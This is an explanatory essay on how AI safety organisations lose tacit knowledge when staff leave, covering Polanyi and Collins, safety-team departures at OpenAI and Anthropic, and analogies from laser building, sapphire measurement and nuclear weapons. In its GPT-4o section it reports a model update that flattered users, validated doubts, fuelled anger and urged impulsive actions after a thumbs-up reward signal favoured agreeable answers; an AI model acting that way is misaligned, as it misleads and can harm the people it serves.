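# Institutional memory for AI safety: what is lost when researchers leave and whether tools can keep it

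## What AI safety staff know and how organisations remember it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. People in the field learn a lot that never appears in a published paper, and some of them then leave. Organisational memory is what an organisation can still recall and use from its past, through its people, routines, records and tools. Organisational forgetting is the decline of that memory over time, which can happen even when nobody leaves. The Society of American Archivists' *institutional memory* entry describes a narrower concept, the mostly unrecorded memories of employees, especially the stories that explain why the organisation made a decision or adopted a procedure.

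*tl;dr* (2024), a paper on why AI will not take over software engineering, describes how software companies lose knowledge when engineers leave, because the engineers never documented it and their successors can hardly recover it from the code. Finding faults depends heavily on this knowledge. Successors in AI safety can recover less from code, because nobody wrote a language model's behaviour line by line. Safety staff learn much of what they know about a model by watching what it does.

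### The work and what it teaches

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that the maker of ChatGPT ran on a new model before release. Staff ran evaluations, repeatable tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, on subjects from mathematics to personality. A separate set of safety evaluations could block a launch. These dealt mostly with malicious users, though staff also tested answers about suicide and health. For the most capable models, they checked whether the release could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they brought in red teams, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Experts also spent long stretches talking to each candidate, which the company called a "vibe check". The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of users on the old version.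 For big launches, OpenAI published a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Other safety staff write usage policy or study what happens to users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 40 current and former employees, describes researchers who worked with a team at MIT to follow 981 people through a month of daily ChatGPT use. Outside the companies, public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR test other developers' models, so their staff depend on the access those developers give them. They tend to learn more about how different companies' models compare and less about why one company trained its model as it did.

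People who do this work learn how models fail. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the company's language model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance back. This is an example of a failure mode, a specific way in which a model, a test or a safeguard goes wrong, and someone who has seen one knows where to probe next time. Staff also learn which tests mislead. Users often give a thumbs-up because the model agreed with them, for example, so treating it as a measure of quality can mislead.

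Staff also know why a safeguard has its present form. OpenAI's usage policy of 2021 barred developers from using its models for adult content. The reason was Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, whose users had become so attached that some wrote of needing their companions to manage depression. Employees argued over this in memos and on the messaging service Slack, but a newcomer who reads the policy sees only the rule. By October 2025 OpenAI was preparing to allow erotic conversations for adults, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. Knowing what colleagues had seen five years before would help people judge whether he was right.

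Safety staff also know whom to ask. When OpenAI's researchers began studying emotional attachment in 2024, the company had never studied it in its own users, and one researcher described the work to the Times as going into the darkness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say whether the team spoke to anyone from the Replika debate. An hour's conversation with such a person would have taken little effort.

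### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is written down or coded so that others can use it without its author. Tacit knowledge is what a person knows how to do or notice but has not put into words, or cannot. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the classic account in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He began with ordinary skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may ride well while holding a wrong theory of how she does it.

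Polanyi bases his explanation on two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole while relying on many small muscular movements that she does not attend to. If she turns her full attention to those movements, she can no longer ride smoothly. We recognise a face in the same way, by relying on its features while attending to the person. Medical diagnosis also works this way, so a student may know every symptom in the textbook and still have to learn at the bedside what the disease looks like in a patient.

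People do teach skills, and Polanyi accepted that a film of a cyclist can show exactly which muscles move. But he argued that the analysis is never complete, and that a learner who has mastered each movement must still discover how to combine them. Instruction succeeds only because the pupil works out what the teacher's words leave out. Polanyi's answer leaves it unclear what "cannot tell" means, and *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of the literature, finds the same ambiguity in his later slogan that we can know more than we can tell. The slogan could mean that we cannot tell it all at once, or that there are parts nobody could ever tell. The difference matters to an employer because a long interview with a departing colleague would recover everything only if the first reading is right.

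In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) dealt with the ambiguity by dividing tacit knowledge into kinds, based on the obstacle to writing it down.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. The holder may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the other person needs to hear it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. In the 1970s he visited six British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser and found that nobody had succeeded from written sources alone. Every scientist who got one working had learned something essential in conversation, and Collins later judged that much of this knowledge was relational. In AI safety, an evaluator might be able to tell the training team in one sentence that thumbs-up data favour agreeable answers, but not do so because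 they assume the team already knows. The blog Nintil describes a similar category, "private explicit knowledge". Its example is an expert who can warn a caller off a promising thirty-year-old paper because a friend was there when the work was done.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle or touch-type. A practised typist slows down when consciously following the rules. AI safety has no good example. Its staff type, but little depends on how well they do it. One could stretch the term to cover a tester's instant sense that a chatbot's reply is wrong, since Collins counts the individual brain along with the body. But that sense seems to draw mostly on knowing how people ought to talk to one another.

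*Collective* tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person draws from the society around them. Cycling through traffic requires it because the rider must understand how other road users expect them to behave, whereas staying upright on the bicycle is somatic, or bodily, knowledge. Collins argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Deciding when a chatbot's warmth has turned into flattery looks like the same kind of judgement, since the standard depends on what a community accepts, and communities differ.

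Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, at least "as far as we can foresee". He leaves open that a future science of social life might change this. He also insists that the three kinds usually occur together, which makes it hard to separate out the relational part of a tester's expertise and write down only that. In *Hivemind*, Sundaresan (2026) proposes a design that lets employees' AI assistants exchange what they have learned from their users. He accepts the same limit, saying that such software can begin to approximate relational knowledge but not the other kinds. He has not measured whether approximating relational knowledge benefits a company.

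*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* makes a different objection, that Collins confuses a task with a person's knowledge of the task. Polanyi gave a formula for the curve a cyclist must steer to correct a given tilt. A robot with fast enough reactions might ride by using it, and Collins concludes that this part of cycling is less tacit than it seemed. But the robot's success would not change what a human cyclist knows. The objection seems right, and it implies that an AI safety team that automates one of a tester's checks does not gain the tester's ability to notice a fault that nobody has thought to check for.

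### Where an organisation keeps its memory

An organisation has no single mind, so its "memory" is partly a metaphor, and what it retains is scattered. The standard inventory of where it is kept, published by the management scholars Walsh and Ungson in 1991, lists individuals, culture, transformations, structures and ecology. Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* explains that culture here means the shared language and frameworks through which members interpret events, and that transformations are procedures and formal systems. Structures are the roles people fill, and ecology is the physical layout of the workplace. The inventory has no separate category for an organisation's own databases, which would be an odd omission for an AI company today.

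More simply, an organisation's knowledge can be divided into what is held in people, routines, records and tools. People hold knowledge such as a tester's feel for a model. Routines include a launch review where staff ask the same questions every time, even after the person who invented it has moved on. Records include memos, system cards and postmortems (written accounts of what failed, why, and what will change). Tools include evaluation suites and training code. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* recommends building lessons into work processes or a product's architecture, so that employees have less to remember.

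Some of the laser builders copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that its inductance mattered. Their lasers worked, but they could not have explained the lead to a newcomer. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this was knowledge, since copying was enough to make the lasers work. A safeguard can survive the same way, as a setting that every new version inherits and nobody can justify. An engineer working to a deadline may then see no reason for the setting and remove it, leaving users without its protection.

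Groups also remember by dividing the work. The psychologist Daniel Wegner studied couples, in which one partner might keep track of birthdays and the other of the car. He called this transactive memory, which combines each person's own knowledge with a shared sense of who knows what. Wegner described three processes in terms borrowed from computer networks. Members update their directory as they learn what the others know, allocate new information to whoever should hold it, and coordinate retrieval by working out whom to ask. At an AI developer, this might mean that everyone sends questions about self-harm to one researcher, who learns more about the subject from each new case. When she leaves, the company loses her knowledge, and for a while her colleagues' sense of who knows what is out of date.

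An official list of experts may not be a good replacement for all this. Wegner and two co-authors predicted that close couples would remember less well if an experimenter imposed a scheme for who should remember what, because it would conflict with the one they already had. Sundaresan adds that people have to keep such a directory up to date, and they stop when they get busy.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

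OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies to models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. It flattered people and, by OpenAI's own account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the answer that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It published two postmortems within the week.

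The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second explains the mechanism. Late in training, a model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. For this update, engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, while the ratings favoured agreeable answers.

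Before the launch, the offline evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release checks measured sycophancy. Researchers elsewhere in the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

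OpenAI says it had to choose between holding the update back because of testers' subjective impressions alone and relying on the numbers. It launched the update because users who had tried the model responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found the new version off. The Times describes that version as too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the people in the channel never formally objected to sycophancy by name. Both also come from interested parties, since a company explaining a mistake has reason to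 remember the warning as vague, and the employees who gave it have reason to remember it as clear. On OpenAI's account, the testers had tacit knowledge that they only half put into words, whereas on the employees' account the knowledge was already explicit and the company gave it too little weight.

Sycophancy was already a known problem. A researcher had written about "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, a rival developer, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company therefore had the lesson in its records and, to some degree, among its staff, but had not made it part of the process for deciding launches. The rollback was also imperfect. Altman said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. According to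 Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, widen its other tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It would give spot checks more weight in the final decision and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. The earlier postmortem had also promised changes to training and to how the company uses feedback, with more weight on users' long-term satisfaction. Most of these promises put the lesson into routines and tools, but the value of spot checks depends on the testers, whom OpenAI describes as experienced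 model designers who have internalised the Model Spec and who bring "judgment and taste".

People who want AI developers to stop repeating such failures disagree about where to start. Some would concentrate on keeping experienced staff, because their intuition for how models go wrong is lost when they leave. Others would record incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or broke its limits, along with near misses, and share those records between organisations. A more technical group wants to automate each lesson, for instance as a regression test, which checks every new version for a past failure. Sceptics answer that OpenAI's testers still worked there and spoke up, and that better memory will do little as long as companies have stronger reasons to launch than to act on warnings.

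## Departures from AI safety teams since 2020

An AI company can lose a member of its safety staff when the person resigns, or when the company dismisses them, dissolves their team or reassigns them to other work. The kind of departure matters for organisational memory because colleagues can still question somebody who has been reassigned, but may never hear again from somebody who has joined a rival. Most of the publicly known cases come from OpenAI, which may reflect press attention as much as how well other companies keep their staff.

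### The founders of Anthropic

In 2021 Dario Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark and other colleagues, and they founded Anthropic. He argued that OpenAI had become too commercial, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson reprinted in Mint. *End of an Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, adds that the founders had reportedly tried to push out Sam Altman over safety concerns, which Anthropic disputes.

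All three had helped write a February 2019 OpenAI paper on the policy implications of GPT-2, an early language model. When Miles Brundage, another of its seven authors, resigned in October 2024, Alec Radford was the only one still at the company. Colleagues who lose one expert can usually turn to whoever knows the subject second best, but when a group leaves together, that person has often gone too.

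### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and gave it less than four years to work out how to make AI systems safe when they are much smarter than people. The company also promised the work a fifth of its computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, less than a year into their safety team's plan. Leike said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Sutskever said he was confident that the company would build safe artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company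 prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into wider research.

Researchers can stay at a company after their team is dissolved. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024, said that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work, but that many had left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 employees had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Those who left included Jeffrey Wu, a lead author on the GPT-2 technical paper, and John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work and went to Anthropic. Kokotajlo thought that people had given up one by one, without coordination.

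OpenAI's reply to Goldman defended its safety record and did not address the number. The estimate therefore comes from a single critic, Kokotajlo, who had left four months earlier. His figures mean that slightly under half of the staff had left, but Obsolete later overstated this as "more than half", citing Fortune's report.

Employees leaving OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep quiet. According to Obsolete, the company had required them since at least 2019 to sign lifelong non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to a journalist. Such an agreement would discourage anyone from publishing a frank account of what had gone wrong, though it would not stop an employee from briefing a successor.

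### AGI Readiness and its handover

Brundage described his handover in unusual detail. In more than six years at OpenAI, he had been a research scientist on the policy team, then head of policy research, and finally senior adviser for AGI readiness. In that last role, he advised executives and the board on how prepared the company was to develop and govern increasingly capable systems. He had also helped write several versions of the company's rules on what staff may publish, and he said that how tight those rules were was one reason he left.

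OpenAI broke up Brundage's team when he resigned. In a farewell message that Obsolete reproduces, he told colleagues that the economic researchers would move to the company's chief economist and the others would join various teams. He was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. He offered to make time for people before he left, and he had already told executives and the board what he thought the company still needed to do.

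This was about as much as anyone could ask of a departing employee, but OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment in early 2026, about sixteen months after creating it, and Achiam resigned that July. Someone who now wants to know why Brundage started one of those projects would have to trace it through two dissolved teams whose leaders have both left.

### The heads of Preparedness

OpenAI also set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its most advanced models could contribute to catastrophes, for instance by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day. By April 2025, Candela had stepped down. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, he had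 become an intern on a healthcare team because he wanted to return to building things after years in management.

Reassignment should do less damage than resignation because colleagues can still reach the person. OpenAI said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tracks and protects against catastrophic risks, and that he would probably remain involved in some capacity. His former colleagues could ask him why the framework took the form it did, if he had time to answer and newcomers knew to ask him.

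OpenAI then divided the team's work among several other teams. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee led by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, took over governance. A spokesperson said the committee's leadership would rotate every year to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". A one-year term is not much longer than the roughly eight months Candela had served. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, and that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

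Madry left OpenAI altogether in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy. He came back in October, and Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) quotes him as saying his absence had been more like a sabbatical. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him to return. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports that Pachocki wanted help with questions about the pace of AI progress and its implications for the company's strategy, and said he valued Madry's judgement. A company can sometimes recover a person's tacit knowledge by rehiring them, though Madry's experience of running Preparedness was by then more than two years old.

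### Departures in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of safeguards research at Anthropic, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let the company's values govern its actions. *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (Intelligibberish, 2026), an anonymous blog post, says that he had led the team since its launch and lists his work as defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, research on sycophancy, and a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic can still consult whatever he and his colleagues wrote up, but Sharma probably also knew which approaches they had tried and abandoned, and researchers often leave those out of their papers.

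In the same month, news broke that OpenAI had dissolved its Mission Alignment team. The company transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. It is unclear how much safety expertise this put at risk. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI as describing the team's purpose as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* says that OpenAI formed the team to help communicate its mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public. If that was its main work, the team would have held less technical knowledge than its name suggests.

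OpenAI had also dismissed a vice-president of product policy. The newsletter Memorandum, citing an earlier press report, says the dismissal followed disagreements over a proposed "adult mode", but does not establish that they caused it. Employees had argued over the same subject years earlier in the Replika debate. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an allegation they dispute. Dismissal probably preserves less knowledge than any other kind of exit, because an employer that has lost trust in someone is unlikely to give them weeks to brief a successor.

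The largest group of departures came in the summer. Achiam resigned in early July, and Johannes Heidecke's exit was reported four days later (Gizmodo, *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*). Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng when she left in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes his work on tests for dangerous capabilities and on rule-based rewards, a training method that scores a model's answers against written rules.

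Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems. An internal successor already knows many of the people and procedures, so OpenAI probably lost less knowledge than it would have by hiring from outside. Agarwal also left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, was reported in August to have left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Someone who stays for such a short time takes less knowledge away because they have had little time to build it up. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, resigned in early October and published an essay criticising its culture, according to Infobae.

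Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was perhaps the most conspicuous of the year, but he did not work on a safety team. He left warning that AI could cause human extinction, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. According to AFP's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he had worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for three years at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. Because his job was to help build models, a count of departures from safety teams should leave him out.

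### Institutes outside the companies

When an institution closes, it is no longer anyone's job to answer questions about its work. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied threats to humanity's survival, closed in April 2024 after almost two decades. Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, wrote a final report to record what the institute had done. Such a report is useful, but it contains only what its author thought worth including. Anyone with a further question has to find a former member of staff who remembers the answer and is willing to help.

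Staff also leave the public bodies that test AI models. According to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026), Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse spent a year at the UK AI Security Institute and then went independent so that she could speak freely. She was a digital communications officer, so her departure doesn't show whether the institute keeps the people who run its tests. Separate turnover figures for technical staff would be needed to judge retention there and at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

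### OpenAI's reasons for merging safety into research

Heidecke's departure followed a reorganisation under which OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, and became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo seen by WIRED, writing that the demands on safety kept increasing because the company was training models at a much faster pace and the time between releases had shrunk.

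There is a good argument for putting research and safety under a single head. This can bring the people who discover a failure mode into regular contact with the people who train the next model, which might have helped before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The former employee's complaint about siloed procedures also supports the merger. Anthropic defends a similar approach and told Olson that safety was embedded across all its key teams and "not siloed into one function".

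One objection is that a manager responsible for research progress may be reluctant to slow it down. Another is that reorganising is itself disruptive. Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had folded its safety organisation into a structure under a research lead. The company had also dissolved Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment and divided up the work of Preparedness, so its safety teams changed at least five times between May 2024 and July 2026. After each change, employees had to work out again whom to ask about what. A merger that lasted several years might well improve OpenAI's institutional memory, but few of its recent arrangements have lasted two years.

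### How many people have left

Outsiders can't easily tell what share of safety staff leaves each year, because the companies reveal so little about who works for them. When Olson asked them for staffing figures in early 2026, they declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or about 3% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

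Glass.ai counted broadly, including people with generic job titles, safety fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for finding faults. It may still have missed employees whose work leaves no public trace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its safety staff materially understated how many people there worked on reducing risks.

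A headcount on a single date would not measure turnover, even if it were accurate. Kokotajlo's estimate measures turnover, but only at one company over a few months, and he counted only people who worked on the long-term risks of AGI. Glass.ai used a far broader definition, so combining the two numbers would not be meaningful.

The headcount is more useful as a hint of how few people may understand a given subject. Mint reports that Anthropic's constitution, an 84-page set of moral guidelines for Claude, had one primary author. If that person left, the company would keep the text but lose the colleague best able to explain the reasoning behind a passage.

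The available figures do not show that safety staff leave faster than other AI researchers. Obsolete looked up the people credited on four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 who worked at OpenAI when the papers came out, only five were still there in October 2024, though the count may include some people more than once. Obsolete acknowledged that five years is a very long time at a start-up. The group also included researchers outside safety, such as Radford, a lead author on the GPT-2 technical paper.

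Senior people have also been leaving other parts of OpenAI. Sachin Katti, the head of infrastructure and compute, set 15 November 2026 as his last day. India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026) names five more senior leaders outside the safety teams who had left or moved to advisory roles in the preceding months. A fair comparison would need departure rates for safety staff and for other researchers at the same company over the same period.

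*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the share of each company's publications that deals with safety. OpenAI's share is higher than its reputation suggests, and it is rising. The comparison between companies is rough, because the data for Google DeepMind come from an index of papers, while those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from posts on their websites. The share also does not measure staff turnover, since papers by new and experienced researchers count equally.

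Growth can reduce the share of staff who remember an organisation's history, even when nobody leaves. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 eleven months later, according to Obsolete, so more than half of its staff had been there for less than a year, and few could have remembered the argument over Replika.

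## The view that the knowledge lives in people

One view is that no system of records can make up for this turnover. On this view, much of what an experienced evaluator knows passes to other people only when they work together, so a company that wants to keep the knowledge has to keep the person, at least long enough to train a successor. The best evidence comes from sociologists who studied what happened when one group of physicists or engineers tried to repeat something that another group had already done and described in writing.

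### Building a laser from written instructions

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much past half an atmosphere. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

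*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, though he has also given the number as six. Five were university departments and two were government laboratories, including a defence laboratory he called Grimbledon.

These laboratories could read a short note in New Scientist from January 1970, a journal article from that June, and the papers that then cited the article, at a rate of about thirteen a quarter. But reading was never enough, and the successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a place that already had a laser running, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a long period. He also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the particulars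 but had never built the laser, and both failed.

A circuit diagram could not convey how short one of the laser's electrical leads had to be, and some builders copied the short lead without understanding it. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that someone who had visited a working laser would build a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone with only the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long.

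But some of the missing knowledge was secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and some of their scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The written sources may have failed partly because rivals wrote them. A later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers would have been a fairer test, but Collins published before he knew whether anyone had succeeded with it. The one laboratory he knew was trying had begun by phoning the article's authors to check the measurements.

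Personal contact could also spread mistakes. One source laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes, and the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. An apprentice in any field can pick up needless precautions this way, and will do so more easily with only one teacher.

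### Measuring the quality of sapphire

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, later followed physicists at Glasgow University who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. A crystal's Q indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

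The Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group worked on it for three weeks, hanging it in twenty different ways, without measuring a Q much above 20 million. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. The group went on trusting him because they had watched him work, though the same reply from a stranger would have sounded like an excuse. He returned the next summer, and after another week they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group soon repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

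Much of what Chekhov taught the Glasgow physicists was mundane. He hung the crystal from fine silk thread, where they had used steel piano wire, and made the suspension as short as possible. He also accepted a poorer vacuum on trial runs, which halved the preparation time for each. The Moscow team had already written in its book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but the right amount is hard to put into words. Chekhov would grease the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists learned to judge from the band of grease on the crystal whether they had used enough.

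They also learned how long to keep trying. Before they met Chekhov, a morning of consistent readings might have persuaded them that they had found the true value. He would keep changing the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed such a result.

The Russian result could also be repeated without a visit. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had done so independently, using tungsten wire. Skilled people can rediscover a technique, but they need a reason to persist. The Glasgow group persisted because it had come to trust Chekhov.

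### Nuclear weapons designers

A skill that people can learn only from one another could die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this could happen even to the skill of designing atomic bombs. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have the documents but still have to reinvent much of the bomb.

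The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines*. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines for modelling an explosion, but they still counted a prediction as pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. They relied on judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust or whether a scratched component mattered. A newcomer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic".

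Nuclear weapons designers have an interest in describing themselves as hard to replace. Many of the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also dreaded a permanent test ban, which would have made them more dependent on computer models. The history of the weapons programmes is therefore a useful check on what they said.

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom worked on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles. This growth shows that the physicists had badly underestimated the engineering, but the engineers may still have been able to write down their solutions once they had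 found them.

Better evidence comes from other countries that obtained those solutions. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the bomb with a detailed diagram. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to reproduce an American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that both came closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it. They also listed reasons for caution. A new programme benefits from knowing how hard the task was for earlier ones, and its staff may bring relevant skills from civil nuclear power. There may also be simpler ways to make a crude bomb.

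An American experiment seems to support the opposite view, with two qualifications. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they had expert feedback that a reader of the open literature would lack. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary took the description to experienced bomb designers. The physicists also had only to design a weapon, whereas much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe lies in making one.

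After the United States stopped nuclear testing, its weapons laboratories had to pass on skills that their scientists had learned through tests. Gusterson (2005) describes weapons scientists using simulations to train successors who would look after devices they could never test. Even a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could alarm a design team. AI evaluators are much better placed, since they can test a model thousands of times if they still have access to it and can afford the computing power.

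### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, an American warhead carried by submarines. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, needed more of it to extend the warhead's life. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed, Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* quotes the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, as saying that NNSA "had lost knowledge" of how to make Fogbank because it had few records from the 1980s and almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the problems added $69 million to the cost and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008.

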